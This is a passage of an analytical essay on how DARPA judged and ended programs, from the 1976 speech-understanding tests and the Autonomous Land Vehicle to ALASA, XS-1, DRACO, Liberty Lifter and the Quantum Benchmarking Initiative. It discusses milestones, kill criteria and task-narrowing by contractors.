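The running score for node *n* at segment *i* is *S*(*n*, *i*) = *m*(*n*, *i*) + max *S*(*p*, *i* − 1), where *m*(*n*, *i*) is the match between the node and the segment, and *p* ranges over the nodes that lead to *n*. After the last segment, the system took the sentence from the highest-scoring complete route.

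This method is called beam search. The system ran quickly when one route was well ahead, because it kept few others, and slowed down when the sounds were ambiguous and it had to keep many. It typically had to compare only about 3 percent of the network with the speech. Because it also kept routes that scored close to the best one, one badly pronounced sound was unlikely to ruin a whole sentence.

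The grammar made this search manageable by ruling out nearly all word sequences in advance. The toy grammar allows only four of the 2,401 four-word strings that its seven words can form. In Harpy's real grammar, an average of about 33 of the 1,011 words could come next at each point.

Woods described early experiments that showed how much such restrictions help. People tried to transcribe speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of its sound frequencies. Working from the sounds alone, they had an error rate of about 25 percent, even though they could list several possibilities. When they used a computer to look up words that fitted their partial transcriptions, and chose the ones that made sense together, they identified 96 percent of the words. Harpy's grammar gave it an extreme form of the same help, but Harpy could not recognize a sensible request that the grammar left out.

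### The 1976 results

Four systems reached the final tests in 1976. Carnegie Mellon built Harpy and Hearsay-II, BBN built HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), and the System Development Corporation (SDC) built the fourth. The table gives the results that Erman and colleagues reproduce. The branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows to come next, and the last column gives millions of instructions per second of speech.

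| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Vocabulary | Branching factor | Semantic error | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 184 | 3 men, 2 women | 1,011 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 man | 1,011 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 men | 1,097 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 man | 1,000 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

SRI also worked on a system, but ran it only with a simulation in place of the part that processes sound.

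Harpy clearly met the numerical targets. It used less than a tenth of the computing allowance and worked in a computer terminal room, although the panel had asked only for a quiet room. The program's steering committee, in *Speech understanding systems* (1977), gives Harpy's sentence accuracy as 91 percent. Its semantic error rate was only 5 percent because some sentences with a wrong word still produced the right query. The test was also large enough to be convincing. Harpy made about nine semantic errors on 184 sentences, and a system with a true error rate above 10 percent would rarely do so well.

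Hearsay-II's pass is much weaker evidence. Its 9 percent error rate comes from two mistakes in 22 sentences, and a third would have put it over the limit. If its true error rate had been 20 percent, it would still have made two or fewer mistakes about one time in seven. Reddy reports a 16 percent semantic error rate when his group ran Hearsay-II with the same grammar on about 100 sentences from its training data. The system may have improved between the two tests, but its good score may also have been luck.

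The two figures for Hearsay-II in the table also show how much the grammar mattered. With the same vocabulary, a grammar that allowed 46 next words instead of 33 raised the error rate from 9 to 26 percent. In another experiment, with 34 sentences, Hearsay-II made more errors on a 250-word vocabulary with a freer grammar (seven, or 20.6 percent) than on the 1,011-word vocabulary with a simple one (four, or 11.8 percent). The difference is only three errors, but it is consistent with the first result. Vocabulary size, the most prominent number in the specification, was a poor guide to how hard the task was.

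BBN suffered most from this. Wolf describes HWIM's grammar, meant for someone managing a travel budget, as a "relatively habitable subset of natural English". At an average point in a sentence, it allowed about six times as many next words as Harpy's grammar. BBN received no credit under the specification for taking on this harder problem, so a team that wanted to pass had good reason to keep its grammar small.

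But grammar does not explain the whole difference, because SDC's system had an easier grammar than HWIM and still did worse. Erman and colleagues point out that Harpy's developers at Carnegie Mellon had tested and tuned it far more than the other teams had tuned their systems, partly because it took little computation to run. They had also settled on a design early, whereas the Hearsay-II and HWIM teams were still making major changes late in the program. There was no agreed way to adjust the scores for task difficulty, so nobody could say how HWIM would have done on Harpy's task.

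### Why a pass did not bring a successor

Reddy was delighted with the result and called it one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. But the National Research Council reports a controversy over the tests, whose details nobody had fully worked out when the program began. Some researchers, including research managers at DARPA, believed the program had failed to meet its objectives.

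Carnegie Mellon did not cheat with Harpy, because the specification openly permitted an artificial syntax and a restricted task. But Roberts had originally wanted a system that could recognize ten times as many words from any speaker. Harpy relied on sound templates tuned to each speaker, and its users supplied about 20 training sentences. In a separate test on strings of spoken digits, it got 2 percent of words wrong. The error rate rose to 7 percent with general templates and 20 speakers, ten of them new, and to as much as 11 percent over the telephone. Someone who remembered the original aim could understandably feel that the hard part was still unsolved.

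A researcher at Stanford's AI laboratory had raised this problem in a memo of November 1973, three years before the tests. The researcher accepted that the 1971 plan had been sound but thought that two years of progress had made it out of date. Xerox, IBM and Bell Laboratories had entered the field, and the work had already shown that a system for a few speakers and a very limited subject was achievable on time. The researcher proposed that ARPA drop such systems and aim for English rich enough for a conversation with an eighth-grader, with untrained speakers who would repeat at most a sentence or two before starting. That would force researchers to find out at once whether their methods could be extended. It would also leave room for smaller projects, which would otherwise have little to do once the large teams were finishing complete systems. Stanford's laboratory was not among the program's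 main contractors, so the researcher had some interest in leaving room for smaller projects.

The memo was right that a pass would leave the question of extension open, but it was too early to treat a pass as certain. Carnegie Mellon's first system, Hearsay-I, got 69 percent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Its next system, Dragon, which the university demonstrated five months after the memo, still got 51 percent wrong. Changing the goal in 1973 would also have meant abandoning ARPA's only fixed standard for this work. It would have been better to keep the 1976 test and add a second one with a much freer grammar, so that a team could not pass both by narrowing the task.

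The speech program was running short of money before anyone knew whether it would meet its targets. Major Carlstrom, who managed the program at ARPA, told the workshop in November 1975 that funding was "reaching a very strained point" and that ARPA would probably find it hard to keep paying at the same rate. He was deeply concerned about what would happen when the program ended the following year. Harpy's successful demonstration came ten months after the workshop. By then Roberts no longer ran the office, and Heilmeier did not share his enthusiasm for speech research.

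The dispute over the tests can't have helped, but the timing suggests that a clearer pass would not have saved the work. The specification described success in detail but did not commit ARPA to do anything if the program succeeded. Roberts had intended the work to run for a second five years, but his successors did not have to honor that intention.

### A vehicle with a demonstration schedule

In October 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence and the computers to run it. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted the program to build specific military applications, which he expected to advance the underlying research. One of them was the Autonomous Land Vehicle. Roland explains that DARPA had first considered an underwater vehicle, which would have had no obstacles to avoid, but the Navy already had secret projects in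 that area. DARPA chose instead to build a land vehicle for the Army, which had no requirement for one.

The speech panel had been free to scale down what ARPA asked for, whereas Clinton Kelly, the DARPA official responsible for the vehicle, set its schedule himself. He asked experienced vision researchers what milestones would be reasonable, thought their answers far too cautious, and added about 20 percent. After they objected, he settled on a schedule that still seemed too easy to him and too hard to them.

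The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the main contract in August 1984, worth $10.6 million over 42 months, with an option for a second phase worth another $6 million. The company put a fiberglass shell, ten feet high and fourteen feet long, on an eight-wheeled chassis. A video camera on top filmed the road. One program found the edges of the road in each picture and calculated the center line, a second chose a path, and a third controlled the steering and brakes. Martin Marietta later added a laser scanner, which measured the distance to objects ahead.

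The main public tests took place at the company's site near Denver.

| Demonstration | What DARPA required | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | About 1 km of mostly straight paved road at low speed; it could drive blind for up to 25 percent of the time | Covered 1,016 m in 1,060 seconds, 870 m of it under visual control |
| November 1985 | A straight road at 10 km/h, a sharp curve at 3 km/h, a stop at a T-intersection, then a turn and the same course in reverse; no driving blind | Passed, but often behaved erratically |
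| November 1987 | A top speed of 20 km/h, an average of 10 km/h, and obstacles in the road | Reached 20 km/h, averaged 14 km/h, and steered around plastic trash cans at up to 8 km/h |

Another demonstration in June 1986 went so well that Kelly repeated it for the press a few weeks later.

These speeds were well below what the planners had in mind. At 60 km/h, a vehicle would have to interpret a continuous stream of images almost instantly. DARPA estimated that the vision system would need 10 billion to 100 billion instructions per second, while the computers of 1983 could execute 30 million to 40 million. Other parts of Strategic Computing were supposed to supply the faster computers and better vision methods.

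### How the demonstrations took over

DARPA awarded the contracts in the wrong order, hiring Martin Marietta before the vision researchers. MIT did not get its contract until August 1985, after the vehicle's first demonstration, and three other groups joined in 1986. DARPA had also brought the first demonstration forward by six months, perhaps to coincide with congressional budget hearings. Martin Marietta had little new research to use and no time to wait for it, so it bought most of its components off the shelf.

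Seeing the road was much harder than expected. The software could usually tell pavement from dirt, but it made mistakes where heavy vehicles had tracked dirt onto the pavement. Shadows, repair patches, and the glitter of low fall sun on polished pebbles in the surface also caused trouble. One program that had worked in the laboratory sometimes produced a road shape that folded back underneath itself. Its replacement assumed that the road was perfectly flat, so it worked only on flat ground. A third program handled hills but not curves, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

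Martin Marietta aimed for exactly what the next milestone required because the next demonstration was always soon. The flat-road program was a reasonable choice, since the road the company had to cover was flat. One of its partners produced an obstacle-avoidance program so specialized that the partner could not even test it in a parking lot. Both programs helped the vehicle toward its milestones but were of little use for driving elsewhere.

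The preparations also used up the vehicle's time. In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, the company ran more than 400 tests, 60 of them over the whole track. DARPA had meant outside researchers to try their own methods on the vehicle, but they had little opportunity. Its computers did not run Unix, the operating system most academics used, and Martin Marietta had no connection to the ARPANET, so moving a program to the vehicle took a lot of on-site work. The emphasis on speed also made the company neglect questions best studied slowly, such as how to divide a picture into meaningful parts. Charles Thorpe, who ran Carnegie Mellon's road-following work, feared that the scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

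Gilliam (2025), in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA*, is more critical of the company. He writes that Martin Marietta pressed DARPA for specific intermediate benchmarks and then met them with as little new technology as possible, ignoring the spirit of the contract. He also blames new procurement rules, which made it harder for DARPA's managers to work out a plan with researchers before the bidding. Roland's history makes the company's conduct look more understandable. The company's engineers had to show a working vehicle every few months, and a public failure would have embarrassed the whole Strategic Computing program. They also became more willing to work with the universities once they saw how hard the problem was. By 1987 the company had rebuilt the vehicle to run the researchers' software and had sent an employee to study with Thorpe.

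The program's best result came that summer, outside the formal demonstrations. A team from Hughes, another contractor, used the vehicle to test its own planning software. The vehicle drove itself across open country on a route it had chosen from a digital map, avoiding gullies, bushes and rock outcrops. DARPA had originally wanted outsiders to run this kind of experiment.

### Cancellation after a successful run

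On 6 November 1987, the day after the vehicle had beaten its required average speed, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers came to Denver to review the program. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven". He said the company spent much of its time shopping for existing techniques to put together for a show. On the panel's advice, DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle only as a test bed for researchers.

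Kanade's criticism fits the rest of the evidence, but he was not neutral. Carnegie Mellon had its own vehicle, Navlab, which its researchers started because they were frustrated with Martin Marietta's. In 1985 they proposed converting two vans for less than $1.2 million, but budget cuts left them with one. It first drove at ten centimeters per second, and nobody expected the team to demonstrate it to Congress.

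Few researchers wanted to use the Denver vehicle after the review. Many preferred to take recordings from its sensors back to their own laboratories. The first phase had cost more than $13 million, and keeping the test bed running would cost another $3 million to $4 million a year, plus $2 million for supporting projects. The Army still had no use for it. One officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. DARPA cancelled the program in April 1988, a few days after Kelly left the agency.

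DARPA ended the program because it was expensive, had no customer, had lost its sponsor and was adding little to the research. The vehicle had not failed any test that could have triggered the decision. These were good reasons, and most of them had been visible for some time. The Army had shown little interest from the beginning. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, had worried from the start that a contractor under pressure to perform would have no time for experimental software, and partly for that reason he had paid for a separate small vehicle at a university. But the demonstrations kept going well, and nothing in the schedule required DARPA to check whether the research was making progress.

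### What later work took from each program

When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, as part of Strategic Computing, its managers and the researchers agreed in advance on how to test the systems. The agency then held annual evaluations with the National Bureau of Standards, using carefully designed tasks and test materials. Companies and universities from other countries joined in, and the best techniques spread quickly among them. Critics thought the common tests also narrowed the range of methods people were willing to try. Still, agreeing on the tests in advance directly corrected what had gone wrong in 1976, and the dispute over Harpy was partly responsible for the change.

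The most valuable technical legacy probably came from Dragon, a system that would have failed the 1976 test. James Baker built it at Carnegie Mellon using a statistical model of speech called a hidden Markov model. Dragon searched every possible route through its network, which made it more accurate than Hearsay-I but five to ten times slower. Harpy adopted Dragon's single network but left out its transition probabilities, which express how likely one state is to follow another. Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked on the same approach, founded Dragon Systems in 1982. In 1997 the company released a dictation program for ordinary computers with a 23,000-word vocabulary. Reddy's *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* describes Sphinx, a 1987 system that combined statistical learning with human knowledge of speech. Sphinx had a large vocabulary and could accurately recognize continuous speech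 from any speaker, which is close to what Roberts had asked for in 1971.

Hearsay-II also influenced later systems, although it had barely passed its test. Its separate programs, each with a different kind of knowledge, worked together by posting guesses on a shared "blackboard". Researchers adapted this design for interpreting images and working out the structure of protein crystals. Navlab's software used a variation of it to help a van find its way through a park in Pittsburgh.

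The Autonomous Land Vehicle left less behind. Carnegie Mellon continued with Navlab after the cancellation. Its next version, built on an Army truck, used neural networks, which Strategic Computing had discounted, and drove at up to 62 miles per hour on the highway. From 1991, DARPA started new programs for unmanned ground vehicles. These also had demonstrations, but this time the Army helped pay for them, a lesson from the Denver vehicle that was more about customers than about technology.

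### What better exams would have needed

In both programs people met a target by narrowing the task, but the remedies are different. The speech specification needed a minimum difficulty as well as a maximum error rate. Requiring the grammar to allow at least 100 next words on average would have ruled out Harpy's grammar. All four systems would have failed that test, and DARPA could have decided about a successor with a clearer idea of what remained to be done. The number would have been hard to choose in 1971, when no one had much experience with connected speech, but the panel could have required each team to report results on a second, less restrictive grammar.

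DARPA needed a test that the vehicle's builders could not rehearse. Hearsay-II was at least tested on sentences that were new to it, whereas Martin Marietta ran its vehicle over the test track repeatedly before showing it to visitors. A suitable kill criterion might have been to end the contract if, by the end of 1985, the vehicle could not follow an unfamiliar paved road chosen by someone outside the company. The vehicle would very likely have failed, given how its behavior changed with the season and even from one test to the next, and DARPA would have known this more than two years before it cancelled the program.

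The same criterion would have stopped Carnegie Mellon, whose first road-following vehicle sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads and needed masking tape to mark the edges of the path. A strict accuracy test for speech systems in 1974 would also have eliminated Dragon, which was getting half its sentences wrong. Ending either project would have been a mistake. For work at that stage, a funder would have done better to ask whether error rates were declining on new roads and new sentences, and to reserve the fixed threshold for a contractor such as Martin Marietta that was asking for several million dollars more.

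## Aircraft and space programs that DARPA cancelled

The Autonomous Land Vehicle lost its funding even though it passed its demonstrations. Between 2015 and 2025, four DARPA aircraft and space programs ended before their vehicles flew. ALASA, a rocket designed to launch from a fighter jet, ended after its propellant exploded in tests. The XS-1 spaceplane ended when its builder, Boeing, withdrew. DARPA stopped work on the nuclear rocket DRACO and the heavy seaplane Liberty Lifter mainly because it no longer thought they were worth the cost. The agency had published detailed goals for all four programs, but most of the reasons for ending them had little to do with those goals.

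### ALASA: a propellant too dangerous for a piloted aircraft

According to DARPA's *ALASA*, a summary of the program, launching a small satellite cost more than $30,000 a pound, and the satellite had to share its rocket with others. The agency wanted to spend less than $1 million, or $10,000 a pound, to put a 100-pound satellite into low orbit within 24 hours of a request. An F-15 would carry the rocket to high altitude and release it, so launches would no longer depend on a few fixed sites that rain could close. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) adds the goal of moving the whole operation to another airfield in 12 hours.

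In March 2014 Boeing won a contract to build and demonstrate the system, potentially worth $104 million according to SpaceNews. DARPA budgeted $30.4 million for ALASA in fiscal 2014 and $60 million in 2015. Boeing's design depended on NA-7, a new propellant that premixed acetylene and nitrous oxide. Most liquid-fueled rockets keep their fuel and oxidizer apart until both reach the engine. Storing them together meant the rocket needed less plumbing and could carry more payload, but it also meant the propellant could explode in the tank.

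In its February 2015 budget document, DARPA listed some of ALASA's challenges: separating the rocket from the aircraft in flight, replacing the usual launch-range procedures, and getting the cost down to $1 million. DARPA did not present the list as complete, but it notably left out the propellant, NA-7, even though it planned to test the propellant's handling that year. In April NA-7 exploded during a test in Utah, and in August it exploded again. In November DARPA stopped developing the rocket and dropped the twelve launches planned for the 2016 fiscal year. Brad Tousley, who directed the office in charge, said that NA-7's performance was "still great", but officials thought the propellant too risky to store on a piloted aircraft.

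DARPA does not seem to have published a limit on how much risk it would accept from the propellant. This hardly mattered after two explosions had made the danger clear, but a criterion could have been more useful earlier. DARPA began detailed design of the rocket in 2014, before it knew whether anyone could handle the propellant safely. If it had required the propellant to pass a series of storage and handling tests before detailed design, it might have discovered the danger for less money.

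Private companies were also making it cheaper to launch small satellites, and DARPA said it would consider working with them. Tousley suggested that a cheap, quick commercial launch of a DARPA payload "might validate the goals of the program". Such a launch would show that the goals were achievable, but not that ALASA was a good way to achieve them. Two earlier DARPA attempts at cheap, fast launch had also ended without reaching flight tests, so one can reasonably argue that the agency was too slow to question the approach.

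DARPA continued safety tests on NA-7, which Pamela Melroy, Tousley's deputy, thought might suit a rocket launched from the ground. It also kept ALASA's mission-planning software and its work on automatic systems for destroying a rocket that goes off course. DARPA's *XSP* lists some of that flight-termination technology as part of the spaceplane, the agency's next attempt.

### XS-1: the builder withdraws

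DARPA started XS-1, later called XSP, in 2013. The agency wanted an unmanned booster about the size of a business jet that would take off vertically, release a disposable upper stage near the edge of space and land on a runway. It was meant to fly ten times in ten days, with each launch eventually costing as little as $5 million.

The targets became easier as the program went on. The 2015 budget document and DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) describe what the test vehicle was to demonstrate:

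| | February 2015 | March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 10 in 10 days | 10 booster flights in 10 days |
| Speed | Mach 10 or more | Mach 3 to Mach 10 |
| Payload | Access to orbit for 3,000 to 5,000 pounds | One flight with 900 pounds, plus a design for more than 3,000 |
| Cost | One-tenth of the existing cost | A "reduced cost" |

Some of this was sensible, because a prototype does not have to do everything a working vehicle does. But the 2019 document replaced a tenfold saving with an unspecified one, even though lower cost was the main argument for the program. DARPA still had its goal of $5 million a launch, but that goal was for a future commercial service, and the test vehicle did not have to demonstrate it.

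The schedule slipped too. SpaceNews reported in 2016 that DARPA had originally planned to choose one team in 2015 and fly in 2018. It chose Boeing in May 2017 and planned to begin test flights in 2020. In March 2019 the agency still expected to spend that fiscal year finishing the detailed design and starting to build the major subsystems, which left very little time before the 2020 flights.

The program did pass one demanding test. In mid-2018, engineers fired its engine ten times in ten days. They had built the engine from parts left over from the space shuttle program and NASA's Space Launch System, so the test showed that a mature type of engine could be ready again quickly, but it could not show whether a whole spaceplane could be.

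In January 2020 Boeing told DARPA it was leaving the agency's spaceplane program immediately. Spaceflight Now's *Boeing backs out of DARPA spaceplane program* reports that DARPA had committed more than $156 million since 2014, including $34 million four months earlier. Judging by federal contracting data, more than $100 million of private money also went into Boeing's work. Boeing said it had decided after "a detailed review" and would move its investment to other programs. A DARPA spokesman said the withdrawal effectively ended the program, although its objectives were still of interest.

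DARPA maintained that the engineering work had found "no technical showstoppers". Even if that is right, it is a weak result for a program that was meant to fly a vehicle and had not yet assembled one. Boeing's exit after such a large investment is weak evidence in the other direction, because the company did not say whether it had concluded that the vehicle would never make money or needed the money elsewhere.

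None of the published goals covered a partner's withdrawal, but DARPA could have added a condition requiring Boeing to commit its share of the flight-test costs before the agency made its later payments. That would not have kept Boeing in the program, but DARPA might have learned of the company's doubts before September 2019. The agency was left with design studies, the engine results and a new kind of composite fuel tank that works without an inner liner.

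### DRACO: cheaper launches and a reactor that was hard to test

DRACO (Demonstration Rocket for Agile Cislunar Operations) was an attempt to fly a nuclear thermal rocket, in which a reactor heats liquid hydrogen, which expands and rushes out through a nozzle. According to DARPA's *DRACO*, such an engine uses propellant two to five times as efficiently as a chemical rocket and has a far higher thrust-to-weight ratio than electric propulsion. A military spacecraft could use it to move quickly through cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon.

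DARPA asked for $10 million to begin the work in fiscal 2020, and Breaking Defense (2020) reported a request for $21 million the following year. NASA joined in 2023 and committed up to $300 million. The planned test flight slipped from 2025 to fiscal 2026 and then, as DARPA (2023) announced with NASA, to fiscal 2027.

Of the four programs, DRACO had the most detailed published criteria. DARPA's call for proposals, *Demonstration Rocket for Agile Cislunar Operations (DRACO) Phase 2 and Phase 3* (2022), required bidders to suggest entrance and exit criteria for every design review, subject to government approval. By the preliminary review, the contractor had to show that its design could meet the performance thresholds, that it could build the system and that its launch safety plan was feasible. It had to state each risk in "if/then" form, with a plan for reducing it. Costs had to stay within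 limits the contractor had defined. In orbit, the engine had to reach full power, shut down and attempt to reach full power again.

These criteria could have exposed a bad design, but they did not require anyone to check whether the engine was still worth building. Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, gave the engine's diminished value as the main reason for the cancellation in June 2025. Breaking Defense's *DARPA’s DRACO nuclear propulsion project ROARs no more* (2025) quotes him as saying that two founding assumptions had weakened: launches had become much cheaper, largely because of SpaceX, and in newer analysis nuclear thermal engines no longer looked like the best choice for DARPA's intended missions.

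The cheaper launches become, the more missions a nuclear engine needs to pay for itself. Suppose the engine costs *R* to develop and saves *m* kilograms of propellant on each mission, and launching a kilogram costs *c*. The engine then pays for itself after *N* = *R* / (*m* × *c*) missions. A hypothetical engine that costs $2 billion to develop and saves 20,000 kilograms a mission would save $100 million each time at $5,000 a kilogram, and pay for itself after 20 missions. At $500 a kilogram, it would need 200 missions. The calculation leaves out the extra cost of building and operating each nuclear engine, and the value of getting somewhere faster, which was a large part of DARPA's original argument.

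McHenry in effect asked two of Heilmeier's questions again mid-program. The answer to "how is it done today" had changed because launching ordinary propellant had become cheaper, and this weakened the answer to "who cares". The change was partly foreseeable, since DARPA had cited progress in commercial launch when it stopped ALASA in 2015. Part of the change was still a forecast, because McHenry's argument relied partly on SpaceX's Starship, which had flown nine times by then with only four flights counted as successes.

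The reversal on electric propulsion is harder to explain by events. In 2022 DARPA dismissed it, including versions with a nuclear power source, as "prohibitively slow" for urgent missions. Three years later McHenry thought nuclear electric propulsion was probably the better long-term choice, partly because its reactor would also supply a spacecraft with electricity. He did not claim that it had become fast, so DARPA appears to have changed its mind about how much speed matters compared with electrical power.

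DRACO also had practical problems before its cancellation became public. Machi's *Nuclear Reactor Test Requirements Put DRACO Launch Plans On Hold* reported that the 2027 launch was on indefinite hold. The Space Review's *Making a new case for space nuclear power* quotes McHenry on "infrastructure barriers" to testing the engine on the ground. He did not want DARPA to spend huge sums improving other agencies' facilities, and he said the program had probably underestimated the risks of launching a reactor. The launch safety and testing criteria did cover these problems. The economic argument may therefore have been only part of the reason for the cancellation, and perhaps the part that was easier to explain in public.

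Bhavya Lal, a former senior NASA official, gave a blunter explanation, which The Space Review also reports: "nobody was asking for it", so dropping DRACO was the easy choice once it ran into trouble. A report by Lal and Roger Myers, a former aerospace executive, puts American spending on space nuclear programs at nearly $20 billion over the decades, with little to show for it. Lal blames the lack of a mission that needed the technology and a habit of starting with overly ambitious systems. On this view, DARPA's main mistake was starting DRACO without a committed user, and the cancellation was predictable. Some senators thought the government was giving up too soon. After NASA proposed ending its own nuclear propulsion work, the Senate Appropriations Committee approved a bill directing the agency to spend at least $110 million on the technology.

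The public learned of the cancellation from NASA's budget request at the end of May 2025. DARPA made no announcement on its website, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and its page on the program says only that DRACO "is now complete". A spokesperson said the agency was passing on what it had learned to NASA and possibly to other defense programs. From July to September, NASA engineers pumped propellant through a full-scale, non-nuclear version of a reactor more than 100 times. They found that the design resisted destructive vibrations, according to the same publication. The tests, the first of their kind since the 1960s, took place about two years after the agencies chose Lockheed Martin to build the spacecraft. DARPA's 2022 plan had called for a similar test within about a year of the start of the second phase.

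A better criterion for DRACO would have compared, at every design review, what a few specific missions would cost with nuclear engines and with chemical ones, using the launch prices customers were paying at the time. DARPA could have set in advance the smallest saving, in money or time, that would justify continuing. It would still have had to decide what a faster trip was worth, but before the program ran into difficulty.

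### Liberty Lifter: a success to its manager, a miss to the director

Liberty Lifter was to be a seaplane about as large as the C-17, a military transport that can carry more than 170,000 pounds. The seaplane would normally fly just above the water, where the cushion of air under its wings reduces drag. DARPA also wanted it to take off and land in rough seas and to be built cheaply with shipbuilding methods. DARPA hired two teams to produce competing designs (DARPA, 2023) and in 2024 chose the team led by Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing company.

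At that point DARPA expected the aircraft to fly by 2027. *Aurora progresses on job to build large seaplane with complex controls*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, later reported that the first flight had moved to 2029 and that the preliminary design review was still to come. DARPA ended the program some months after that, in June 2025.

Officials gave different accounts of how the program had gone. Christopher Kent, the program manager, told reporters that "we've learned we can build a flying boat" able to take off and land in high seas, according to Military Times' *DARPA ends cargo seaplane program, eyes new uses for tech* (2025). But Stephen Winchell, DARPA's new director, later said the program had failed to "meet its metrics". Aerospace America quotes him as saying that manufacturing and several other parts had proved "harder than we thought".

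Both could be right, because they may have been judging different things. Rosenberg reports in *DARPA ends Liberty Lifter wing-in-ground craft programme* that the team had used simulations and scale-model tests to show that the design was technically feasible. It had also made samples with its new manufacturing methods and stress-tested them. That supports Kent on the basic design, though scale-model tests cannot show whether a huge aircraft will survive real waves or how much it will cost. Everstine reports in *DARPA Ends Liberty Lifter Program* that the agency had decided it was not cost-effective or feasible to build the full-scale version. The Aviationist's *Liberty Lifter Ekranoplan Transport Program Scrapped by DARPA* (2025) mentions another unsolved problem, the gap between the rules for aircraft and those for ships.

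Winchell did not say which metrics the program had missed. DARPA had published goals for payload and sea conditions that outsiders could have checked, but it never built the aircraft needed to test them. Liberty Lifter therefore probably belongs with DRACO, as a program whose next step cost more than DARPA thought it was worth, with technical difficulties raising the price. The agency says it is trying to pass on what it learned about design and construction, and the Marine Corps has put $15 million into a smaller electric seaglider from another company, Regent Craft.

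Winchell added that "some 70% of programs don't meet their metrics", but gave no count to support the figure. If the figure is roughly right, a missed metric cannot be enough to get a program cancelled, because DARPA lets most programs run to their planned end. A rule ending every program at its first missed target would then stop most of the agency's work. Winchell said he encourages staff to end their own programs when a concept can go no further, which leaves them to judge when that point has come.

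### Total Information Awareness: cancelled by Congress

Total Information Awareness, a data-searching program that DARPA began after the attacks of September 11, 2001, shows the limits of any criterion based on performance. Critics objected to the government searching the records of people who were not suspected of anything. Congress banned the program in 2003 through the annual defense appropriations act, with an exception for certain tools for foreign intelligence work on terrorism.

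A better test result would not have answered this objection, because a system that searched personal records more effectively would have worried some opponents more. DARPA could have decided in advance whose data the program could use and who would oversee it, and agreed to stop if the program could not work within those limits. Heilmeier's questions would not have prompted DARPA to do this, but the question about misuse that IARPA and ARPA-H later added might have.

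## The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, 2024 to 2026

DARPA launched the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) in July 2024. Companies design quantum computers, largely with their own money, and DARPA pays a separate team of experts to look for reasons the designs will fail. With ALASA, XS-1, DRACO and Liberty Lifter, by contrast, DARPA had to decide whether projects it had commissioned itself were worth finishing.

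A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1 and can be linked so that measuring one affects what to expect from the others. For some problems, such as simulating molecules or breaking much of today's encryption, it should need far fewer steps than an ordinary computer using the best known methods.

DARPA wants to know whether any design can lead, by 2033, to a "utility-scale" quantum computer, meaning one whose computational value exceeds its cost. A company might build a powerful machine that has no profitable use, so the question covers uses as well as hardware. In *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (2024), Joe Altepeter, the initiative's first manager, describes how an earlier DARPA program collected more than 200 possible applications and chose about 15 for closer study. Early results suggested that large machines could be useful to industry,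 but DARPA still calls this unproven because in most cases nobody has finished a rigorous comparison with the best non-quantum methods.

Companies usually advertise their progress by qubit count, a measure Altepeter distrusted. In Breaking Defense's *DARPA plans ‘major expansion’ of quantum computing push next month* (2025), he compares it to judging a space program by the highest altitude anyone has reached so far. By that standard, a fraud with a ladder would beat engineers testing rocket motors on the ground. QBI therefore starts from the finished machine and works backward to what would have to be true for a company to build it.

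### Three stages of scrutiny

The table combines the stages Altepeter set out in 2024 with the companies that DARPA listed as active on 8 October 2026.

| Stage | What the company must provide | Planned length | Maximum DARPA payment | Active companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A full concept for a utility-scale machine and a plausible way to build it | 6 months | $1 million | 2 |
| B | A research plan, its risks, and the prototypes that would reduce them | 12 months | $15 million | 7 |
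| C | Components and prototypes for the government to test | About 36 months, varying by company | $300 million | 6 |

A company first sends a short written summary. If DARPA is interested, the company presents its case to a panel of experts. The current rules, in DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), set aside one hour for the presentation and two hours for questions.

A company that enters Stage A has about three months to write a report on its concept. The government team reviews the report in the fourth month and then spends the rest of the stage examining it. At the end, the team presents its understanding of the design to the company, which then delivers a revised report. This should expose misunderstandings that an ordinary written review might miss. DARPA pays for the opening meeting, the review and the final report, so a company can collect the full $1 million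 and still not advance.

The team assesses fifty items under three headings: the machine's physical parts, how it would work and what people would use it for, and the company's own processes. It grades designs on a five-step scale from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds". A company with excellent qubits could do badly if it had a poor model of the qubits' errors or no reliable supplier for a component.

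In Stage B, the team reviews the company's whole development plan, from error correction to the business case. DARPA pays up to $5 million for tasks common to all companies and up to $10 million more to prepare for hardware tests. The payment for test preparation cannot exceed a third of what the company spends in a year on developing the machine. In Stage C, DARPA's payments in any year cannot exceed half of that spending. A company therefore has to keep finding money elsewhere, and its willingness to do so gives DARPA some evidence of the company's confidence.

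DARPA explained in *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2024) that Stage C should end when the agency and the company agree that the main risks are low enough to finalize the design and begin manufacturing, so the $300 million is not meant to buy a quantum computer.

### The people looking for faults

Engineers call this kind of review independent verification and validation, in which people who did not design a system check whether it meets its specification and whether it would do the job its users need. QBI's version is openly adversarial. GIXtools' *DARPA backs multiple quantum paths in benchmarking initiative* quotes a video in which Altepeter promises to "do whatever we can to show that these companies’ plans won’t work", but also to be honest if they would.

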